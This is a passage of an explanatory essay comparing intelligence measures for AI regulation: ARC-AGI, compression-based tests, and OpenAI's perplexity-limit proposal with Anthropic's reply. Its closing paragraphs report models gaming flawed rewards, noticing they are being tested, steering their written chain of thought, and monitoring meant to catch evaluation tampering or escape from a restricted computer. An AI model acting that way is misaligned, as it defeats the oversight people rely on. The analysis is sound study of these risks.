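Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from general intelligence, that newer versions are often worse than older ones, and that further progress requires combining them with symbolic methods. They give their own method, which searches for short programs, a score of 1.000 "by design", so that score is a reference point rather than a result to compare with the others.

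The scores are weak evidence for those conclusions. The ranking depends heavily on the penalties. Claude 3.5 got four-fifths of the sequences wrong and still tied with Claude 3.7. Many short binary strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so printing the string is close to the best possible answer. ChatGPT-5.2 can very likely copy a short string, since ChatGPT-4o mini can. The newer models may have attempted real formulas and failed, or the instructions may have misled them. Either way, a zero does not show that they are less capable overall.

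Hernández-Orallo criticises SuperARC for not requiring unquestionable answers and for treating cultural knowledge as contamination. Models did much better on integer sequences, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute to memorised formulas, so they left those sequences out of the main ranking. Whether to exclude them depends on whether intelligence includes using what one already knows. Like the KoLMogorov Test, SuperARC uses complexity but leaves out interaction and reward.

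### A language model as the examiner

Hernández-Orallo's own test of October 2026, C-test ONE, instead relies on prior knowledge, because its reference machine is a language model. For example, one pattern lists the first letters of the chemical elements in order (H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N), which is simple only for a machine that knows some chemistry.

The test works because a pattern can be easy to write down but hard to find. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a mid-sized model, invents a pattern in words and generates a series from it. It then looks for rival patterns that fit the visible terms but continue differently, such as repeating H, H, L, B, B, C forever, and shows more terms until no rival is nearly as simple. Finally, Qwen3-14B, a small model with 14 billion parameters, must continue the series correctly with a hint. The item's difficulty is the size in bits of the smallest hint that works,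 plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes when using it. Because the examiner, Gemini, starts from the answer, it can set questions that no existing model can solve.

Of 151 candidate items, 51 passed every check. Hernández-Orallo gave them to 12 language models, which had to supply the next five terms. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. For the ten models he could compare, ability had a correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from two thirds at 129 bits to one third at 190 bits. The hardest item had a difficulty of 380 bits, so the test could still measure stronger models, although few items are that hard.

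These are the most encouraging results for any test in this family, because a difficulty calculated in advance predicted where strong models would fail. But the sample is small, and the difficulties are only upper limits, since a smaller hint might exist. Including time in the calculation added almost nothing, as the size of the hint alone gave a correlation of −0.78. C-test ONE still uses a universal machine and measures complexity in bits. Like the original C-test, it is not interactive, and Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as a next step.

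The choice of machine still matters. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with another small model, Phi-4-reasoning, which certified 38 items. With Qwen3-14B as the machine, the fitted curves predict that Claude Haiku 4.5 would succeed half the time at a difficulty of about 87 bits, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at about 77. With Phi-4-reasoning, the figures are about 78 and 98, so the order reverses. The reversal could be chance, because there were so few items and they differed between the two machines. But a regulator with a cut-off at 90 bits would have covered neither model with the first machine and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the second.

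## Should a measure reward learning rather than skill?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that skill alone is little evidence of a system's intelligence, because its makers can give it as much skill as they like through built-in rules or data. He would give no credit to the giant table of precomputed answers that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent.

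A programmer can write a chatbot as a long list of if/else rules, each with a canned answer to something a user might type. Every new rule makes the chatbot more skilful, but the intelligence involved is the programmer's. Recorded examples can replace the rules. With enough of them, almost every new situation is similar to a stored one, and even a hashtable, which only looks up stored answers, can do well.

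Chollet cites OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet wanted to measure a system's skill relative to the knowledge and practice that went into it.

### The formula, term by term

Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity, but applies it to solutions instead of environments. For each task, let S be the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill, and let K(S) be its length in bits. K(S | x) is the number of bits still needed to produce S when x is available for free. In slightly simplified notation, the measure is:

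I = average over tasks T of [ w(T) × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ], summed over courses of training C

- The scope is the set of tasks in the average, and w(T) is the value that the evaluator places on reaching the required skill at task T.
- C is a course of training that brings the system up to that skill, and p(C) is its probability.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is K(S | practice solution, system at the start) / K(S). The practice solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible in the training situations. GD is the share of S still missing from it and from the system's initial state.
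- P, the priors, is [K(S) − K(S | system at the start)] / K(S), the share of S that the system has before training.
- E, the experience, adds up how many bits of S the new data could supply at each step of training, given what the system knows by then, and divides the total by K(S).

(Chollet's text describes GD as the share of S that the practice solution explains. His formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, and only that reading gives more credit for harder generalisation.)

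Experience (E) counts the relevant information in the data, whether or not the system takes it in. If the system fails to retain something, the same information counts again the next time it appears, so E can be greater than 1.

Suppose two delivery robots practise in the same ten buildings and must then work in buildings they have never seen. The shortest program that works in any building is 1,000 bits long. The shortest one that works in the ten practice buildings stores their floor plans and ignores the signs on the walls, so it lacks 500 of those 1,000 bits. Each robot starts with 100 useful bits. Robot A retains everything it sees and needs 900 bits of experience, while Robot B retains little from each trip and needs 9,900 bits to become equally good.

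| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Final skill | same | same |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| **GD / (P + E)** | **0.5** | **0.05** |

If this is the only task and its value is 1, robot A is ten times as intelligent as robot B. Universal intelligence depends only on the rewards an agent earns, so it would give the two finished robots the same score.

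Suppose the makers of a third robot install the complete 1,000-bit program at the factory. Its priors are 1, and its generalisation difficulty is 0 because nothing is missing from the program, so it scores 0. The thermostat also scores 0 for controlling the heater. It never reaches the required skill in any other task, however long it trains, so those tasks add nothing to its score. Chollet's measure therefore has no high floor to correct, but it also gives a score of 0 to a surgical robot that leaves the factory able to do everything a surgeon can.

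Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because every term depends on the length of a shortest program. They are also more awkward to approximate than Legg and Hutter's, because Chollet's formula subtracts and divides the lengths. Suppose an evaluator of robot A overlooks the 1,000-bit program and finds one of 1,200 bits, with the other estimates unchanged. The priors rise from 0.1 to 0.25, the generalisation difficulty falls from 0.5 to 0.42, and the score falls from 0.5 to 0.42. The lengths also depend on a reference machine, and someone has to choose the scope and the values. Chollet accepted that anyone applying the formula would need a computable approximation, and he also built a test.

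### Three versions of ARC

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, tries to make priors and experience equal for everyone rather than measure them. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it should require only knowledge that people acquire in early childhood, such as what an object is and how to count. Chollet conceded that the test did not quantify generalisation difficulty and that nobody had yet established its validity.

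Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the original version, in which a puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, each no larger than 30 by 30 cells. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by dropping objects to the bottom as if pulled by gravity. The system is given a new first grid and must produce the second. Chollet checked that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each task in the hidden test set, which shows that the tasks are solvable but not how an ordinary person would score.

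ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules. A study found that people could solve all of its tasks without prior training.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, its 135 games come without instructions, and players must work out even what the goal is. The human baseline for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players. The score on a level is

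(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent that solves a level with twice as many actions as the baseline player gets 25% for it. To save money, the organisers planned to stop agents at five times the baseline number of actions, where solving a level is worth 4%. Later levels have more weight in the total score. Only actions that change the game count, so an agent can think for any length of time without losing points.

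The ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded, controls cost in other ways. Entries to its annual contest must run offline on limited hardware, and the 2025 winner spent about $0.20 on computing per task. For commercial models, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows the cost per task next to the score, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently.

| Version | Task | Human baseline | High scores, late 2026 |
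|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | At least one of three people solved each hidden task | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | Untrained people can solve every task | 91.25% (contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn and win a game without instructions | Second-best of ten first-time players | 81.2% (standard set-up), 100% (developer's set-up) |

Claude Opus 5 achieved the ARC-AGI-1 score, as The Decoder reported in July in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The other scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which describes the results the foundation announced on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen's team won the ARC-AGI-2 contest, where the previous year's winning score was 24%. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the set-up adapted to its developer's software. The best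 contest entry scored 72.56%.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out nine months earlier, no frontier model had reached 1% on it. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, built around tasks that require new ideas. Lawmakers who defined a threshold as an ARC score would have to keep changing the test.

### Ability, search or practice?

High ARC scores could come from efficient learning, but also from trying huge numbers of candidate answers or from practising on similar puzzles.

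Chollet's measure allows search, because his formula counts information and not computation. He left computational efficiency for later work. A system that tests a million possible rules per puzzle can therefore score as highly as one that finds the rule immediately. Many of the strong entries of 2025 used refinement loops, in which a program proposes a solution, checks it and revises it, and ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "refinement is intelligence".

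Search alone can solve some ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that evolves short rules to fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. But the 2026 contest winners passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with systems that run offline, so heavy spending on search does not explain that year's best results.

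Practice is a more serious worry. Cognizant trained a small model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC data. After about four hours of training and testing on one chip, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A high score on the original test therefore doesn't require general ability. This model may be closer to Chollet's ideal than the much larger models it competes with, because it had far less experience. However, its designers gave it priors by building in the two-dimensional layout of the grids.

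The evidence on whether ARC-AGI-3 rewards learning rather than skill is mixed. In an early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game when run with software made for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2% without such software, about four times the previous official record. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. It named the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, yet scored below its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

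The results of GPT-6 Astra are harder to dismiss. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It also described the unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to plan its moves. Blind trial and error would have taken far too many actions. Even if OpenAI had trained the model on many similar games, it would still have had to learn each new game's rules quickly.

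This is good evidence that such models learn new games efficiently once they start playing, but it doesn't show that they would score highly on Chollet's formula, which would also count against them everything they learned beforehand, including any practice on puzzle games. Nobody has estimated that earlier learning in bits, the unit his formula requires.

The score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 in the standard set-up, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided developers report the settings and the cost. That seems reasonable for research,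 but in a regulation with a cut-off of, say, 80%, the choice of set-up would have decided whether GPT-6 Astra was covered.

### Six definitions compared

Even if ARC measures learning efficiency, learning efficiency may not be what people mean by intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, optimising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. It uses four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for replacing a vague everyday concept with a scientific one. The new concept should be similar to the old, exact, fruitful and, less importantly, simple. Carnap's example was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that matched ordinary speech less closely but supported more general laws.

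Chen judges fruitfulness by whether researchers can test for the concept and whether the results reflect performance outside the test. Learning efficiency does well on both counts, but it does worst on similarity. Children learn some things more easily than adults, so the definition implies that intelligence declines with age. Chollet's formula strengthens this objection, because an adult who already knows something relevant has higher priors and gets less credit for learning the rest. Chollet could reply that he meant only fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, which psychologists already distinguish from accumulated knowledge. That is a fair defence of the measure, but it makes "general intelligence" a misleading name for it.

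Chen points out that people learn at uneven rates, which makes speed of learning an inexact measure. One student may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes faster. Chollet's formula avoids this vagueness by fixing a required level of skill, but choosing a different level can reverse the order of the two students.

Chen's complaint about simplicity doesn't apply to Chollet's version. Chen treats unlimited data and computing power as premises of the definition, but Chollet mentioned unlimited data to explain why skill is such weak evidence of intelligence.

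Chen prefers to define intelligence as prediction, which is simple and testable, but finds this definition incomplete. It would not distinguish between two people who predict rain equally well when only one takes an umbrella, and it would count a weather-forecasting program as intelligent. Chen therefore proposes defining intelligence as predicting accurately and benefiting from the predictions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, reaches a more modest conclusion, which I see no reason to reject, that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but probably not all of it.

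### Danger comes from skill

A regulator, unlike a psychologist, is concerned with harm, which comes from what a system can do, however it learned to do it. Suppose the two robots were instead programs that find security holes in software, equally skilled and with the same difference in training. An attacker could do equal damage with either, but on Chollet's formula they would score 0.5 and 0.05, and a cut-off at 0.1 would cover only the first. A program whose makers had hand-coded all its attacks would score zero.

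The formula would also give developers an incentive to train a model more on the tasks in the scope before the evaluation. The model would then start with higher priors and have less left to learn, so its score would fall, and the company could escape its duties even though its system had become more capable.

ARC scores don't have this fault, since practice raises them, but they can still miss skill in other areas. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but did badly at simple puzzle games. Its official score was 7.8%. This was partly because the standard test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When the model could keep its reasoning, it scored 38.3% in OpenAI's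 own runs. Even with that higher score, a 50% cut-off would have exempted the model despite its skill at mathematics.

The best defense of Chollet's position is that skill tests measure only what a system can do now. An efficient learner may lack a dangerous skill when tested but acquire it soon afterward from a few documents or a little further training. Removing hazardous material from its training data would offer less protection, and a reassuring test result would go out of date sooner. Regulators could use a measure of learning to spot the risk before the skill appears.

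The warning would be incomplete, because how soon a system learns also depends on how much data and computing power its developer can supply. Robot B needs about ten times as much experience as robot A, but with ten times as many practice trips a day it would be ready at about the same time. In 2026, the warning also did not come early. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 only three months before GPT-5.6 Sol, and the large gains on the test came after models were already producing new mathematics.

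How much weight to give learning depends partly on what one thinks intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who believe in a single capacity that all intelligent systems share to some degree, from pluralists, who see many capacities that can't be ranked on a common scale. It places ARC on the realist side. Realists tend to see superintelligence as the main risk, while pluralists expect different threats in different fields. If the realists are right, efficient learning could lead to many dangerous skills at once, and regulators might be warned of them all by a single test of it. But on the pluralist view, a system could learn puzzle games quickly and chemistry slowly, so regulators would need a separate test for each field.

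Whether a measure rewards learning or skill, a dangerous skill that a system already has should be enough to trigger safeguards. Scores on learning tests could determine how soon the system is tested again for dangerous skills. A high score would bring that test forward, but a low score would not exempt the system from testing or safeguards.

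## Is predicting text a measure of general intelligence?

An AI company now wants to base development limits on prediction, one of the six definitions that Chen compared. People write about almost everything, so a system that predicts all kinds of text well must have learned something about most subjects. For example, it helps to follow the mathematics when predicting the next line of a proof, or to know what a program is for when predicting its next line.

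### Prediction and compression

A good predictor can compress a text, storing it in fewer bits without losing any information. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol with probability p. A symbol to which the predictor assigns a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a symbol with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

Arithmetic coding comes within two bits of this ideal for a whole text of any length. The sender and the receiver have copies of the same predictor. Suppose the text has three words, to which the predictor gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible first words in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the half that belongs to the actual word. The sender then divides that half among the possible second words, keeps a quarter of it, and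 keeps an eighth of the remainder for the third word. The final range has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, and the sender transmits a number within it, which takes six binary digits. The receiver uses the same predictions to divide the range from 0 to 1, finds which word's part contains the number, and repeats this within that part until the text is complete.

Better predictions would leave a wider range and need a shorter message. Conversely, anyone with a compressor can use it to predict text by treating the continuations it stores in fewer bits as more likely.

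If the decompression program counts towards the total, no compressed version can be shorter than the text's Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff's predictor, which gives more weight to shorter programs, would get within a constant number of bits of that length if it were computable. AIXI combines the same kind of predictor with a search for the most rewarding actions. An ideal compressor is therefore a large part of an ideal agent, which is the best theoretical reason for connecting compression with intelligence. The software company Weights & Biases overstates the connection in an article on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by presenting Solomonoff induction as a description of intelligence. Solomonoff's theory covers only prediction, not actions or goals.

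Hutter has offered prize money for compression since 2006. Entrants to the Hutter Prize compress a fixed extract from the English Wikipedia. The extract has been one billion bytes long since 2020. The size of the decompression program counts toward the total, because otherwise an entrant could put the whole extract into it. By late 2024 the record was about 111 million bytes. A large language model might predict the extract better, but an entry that used one would still lose, because a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each is 140 times as large as the extract.

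Developers who test language models leave out the size of the model, because they want to know how well it predicts text it has never seen. To prevent copying, they have to keep the test text out of the training data. They also report the average cost of a token rather than the total size of a file:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. In the three-word example, counting each word as a token, the log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so each prediction was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Dividing the log-perplexity by ln 2 converts it to bits, giving 2 bits per word.

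### The evidence up to 2024

In 2024, Grégoire Delétang, Hutter and colleagues presented work that used the language model Chinchilla as the predictor for arithmetic coding. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla mainly on text, but it compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, the standard formats designed for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. Some of what the model had learned from text evidently helped it compress quite different data.

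Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how well about 30 publicly available language models compressed recent text and how they scored on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. This is strong evidence that loss tracked general ability among the models of that time, but developers had built those models in broadly similar ways, and most of the models had received little reinforcement learning.

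Individual skills were harder to predict. As developers scaled up training, loss fell along a smooth curve, while scores on particular tests often jumped or stalled. Other researchers explained part of this in 2024 by looking at multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give Canberra a probability of 20% and Sydney 15%, while a later model gives Canberra 30% and Sydney 40%. The later model's loss on the correct answer is lower, at 1.20 instead of 1.61, but it gets the question wrong because it now rates Sydney as more likely.

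Averaging over tokens hides skills in a similar way. Suppose that ten tokens in a 1,000-token program decide whether it works, and the other 990 are mostly brackets, indentation and repeated names. A model that raises its probability for the ten decisive tokens from 10% to 90% becomes much better at programming, and its log-perplexity falls by 0.022. A model that instead raises its probability for the other 990 from 95% to just over 97% lowers its log-perplexity by the same amount without becoming much better at programming.

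These results are compatible with Huang's correlation, because averaging over many benchmarks smooths out the jumps in each. They suggest that loss is better suited to setting a limit on general capability than on one dangerous skill.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI relied on this kind of measure long before proposing it to others. In a 2025 interview about GPT-4.5, quoted in the online notes *GPT 4.5*, members of the company's training team said their best test text was OpenAI's own code, because they knew it was not publicly available. They joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

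Pachocki published the results on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post plots the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (those that have been through pretraining but not the later stages) from GPT-3.5 onwards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code. The table converts Pachocki's figures assuming he used natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning.

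| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 | New abilities, not yet known |

With logarithms to base 2, the log-perplexities would already be in bits, and 0.99 and 0.76 would correspond to perplexities of 1.99 and 1.69.

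The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a 100-token passage, a model at 0.76 gives the actual text about ten billion times as much probability as a model at 0.99 does.

Pachocki bases his case for the measure on how models are trained. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge amount of text, then use prompting, further training and reinforcement learning to bring out abilities that pretraining created. If new and surprising abilities come mainly from pretraining, a measure of pretraining should give warning of them. He adds that perplexity has stayed useful for longer than the benchmarks. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, and modern tests would have been pointless for the earlier models.

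But he also says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky making the same point more sharply: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" where each would fall. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an extrapolation from the spacing of past surprises. Its closeness to one bit per token, the uncertainty of a coin toss, has no special significance, because the number of bits per token depends on how the developer splits text into tokens.

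The link between loss and mathematics is also uncertain. As thezvi points out, almost everything about AI models improves over time, so a correlation doesn't establish that the lower log-perplexity caused the breakthrough. Pachocki has some evidence that it did. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the results began to arrive once it upgraded to the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76. This is a better comparison than one between two unrelated trends, but it rests on a single upgrade, and the new model's later training may also have differed.

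Pachocki wants limits because he expects AI to contribute to research on pretraining. Researchers in that field have sometimes missed simple ideas for years, so he thinks that as soon as 2027 AI could produce many advances there in quick succession, as it has in mathematics. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply whether people or AI systems had done the research behind the score.

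His proposal has two stages. By the time anyone first uses a model in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, developers should have shared norms for evaluating it and for attacking the arguments that it is safe. They should also commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects current auditing methods to become less effective between 0.68 and 0.70, and models to become more aware of being tested.

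He lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, although it must be above zero, because code always contains some arbitrary choices.

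He also warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. Testing the two models on different text could therefore make the gap between them look smaller or larger.

Microsoft soon partly addressed the first weakness. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the text and splits it into tokens the same way OpenAI does. Suleyman called this access a special case.

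Other companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models both need 4.8 bits to encode a 12-byte line of code. If one tokenizer cuts the line into three tokens and the other into four, their scores will be 1.6 and 1.2 bits per token, although the models predict the line equally well. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which would give 0.4 for both. That removes the effect of the tokenizer, but companies would still need a common test text. If every company had a copy, any of them could train on it, so an outside body would probably have to keep the text and run the test.

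### A bend in the curve

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line does not depend on OpenAI's unreleased internal model, because they left it out of the fit.

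OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old rate. Anyone setting a limit in that range needs to know which rate to expect.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that the bend occurred because OpenAI, after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the hypothesis that other explanations must improve on and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing and to a lesser extent to automation,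 though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

If gw is right, much of the sevenfold contrast comes from an unusually slow period before 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.23 in about four years between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, or roughly 0.06 a year. The long-run pace may be closer to that than to either of METR's lines. On this account, the fast period is real but would end once OpenAI had used up its backlog of ideas and computing power.

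According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord has a different worry, that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI has acknowledged that the test text is small. This is less of a problem when comparing models than when judging a single model, since every model is tested on the same tokens. It is a bigger problem for claims about general intelligence, because a small sample of one company's code may not be typical even of code.

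thezvi also mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to put more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. The change came much too early to cause the steep fall in 2026, but it could make the curve look flatter before then than it was, and so exaggerate the bend.

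The flat stretch is a bigger problem for the proposal than the steep one. According to thezvi, OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Models became far more capable in that time, so nearly all of the gain must have come from later stages of training.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan answered Pachocki and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores clearly higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare only the shape of this curve with OpenAI's,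 because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

Kaplan agrees with Pachocki about the danger, which is that AI systems might begin to build their own successors without human oversight. He also accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it alone as a limit, and his main evidence is a set of cases in which loss and capability point in opposite directions. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by a Chinese technology site, gives these figures for four of OpenAI's models:

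| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but span 22 points on the index. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss, yet o3 scores 12 points higher. A rule that stopped development at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

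Pachocki could reply that GPT-4.5 had the greater potential, and that OpenAI hadn't developed that potential with the methods it used for o3. This is plausible, and it would explain why loss remains useful for deciding which base model to build on. But people facing an attack by an AI system care about what it can do, and o3 could do more. The reply also implies that a developer can add a great deal of capability after measuring the loss.

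The inversions rule out a limit based on loss alone. They are weaker evidence against the proposal from Pachocki, who combines perplexity with other measurements and already concedes that perplexity misses reasoning. All four models also have losses between 0.876 and 0.904, in the flat part of OpenAI's curve. When losses differ so little, other influences easily determine the order. Comparing models at 0.90 and 0.76 would be a fairer test of whether large gains in prediction bring large gains in capability.

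Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the score. IT之家 connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. According to *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report by the Japanese site oaoage, the score can change with the training set-up and the test format.

Companies normally want their models to do well on benchmarks, but a company near a limit on loss would want its model to look bad at predicting the test text. If that text were code, the company could cheat by leaving some code out of pretraining, measuring the loss, and then training the model on that code in a later stage. Pachocki notes that advances in training can blur the distinction between the stages, so an inspector might find it hard to tell when pretraining had ended.

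The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. If the rewards are flawed, a model can learn to collect them without doing the task properly, or acquire aims its developers did not intend. Training a model to predict text does not reward it for acting on the world.

As evidence, Kaplan cites the results of Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. Scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that kept pretrained models small might therefore make AI systems worse behaved as well as less capable. However, the four models differ in more than size, and Kaplan acknowledges that awareness of testing complicates the comparison. Larger models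 may behave better partly because they more often realise they are being tested.

A pause in pretraining would not stop research on pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) repeats a point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. When the limit rose, they might move through several levels at once, each with abilities nobody had studied. A limit on loss would slow the release of such gains more than their discovery, unless it also covered the smaller experiments in which researchers look for them.

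In his reply, Kaplan accepts Pachocki's point that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when asked to. Lower loss may therefore make models harder to monitor, even when it doesn't raise their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Kaplan still expects monitoring to help catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with evaluations or escaping from a restricted computer, as long as the monitoring models grow stronger in proportion.

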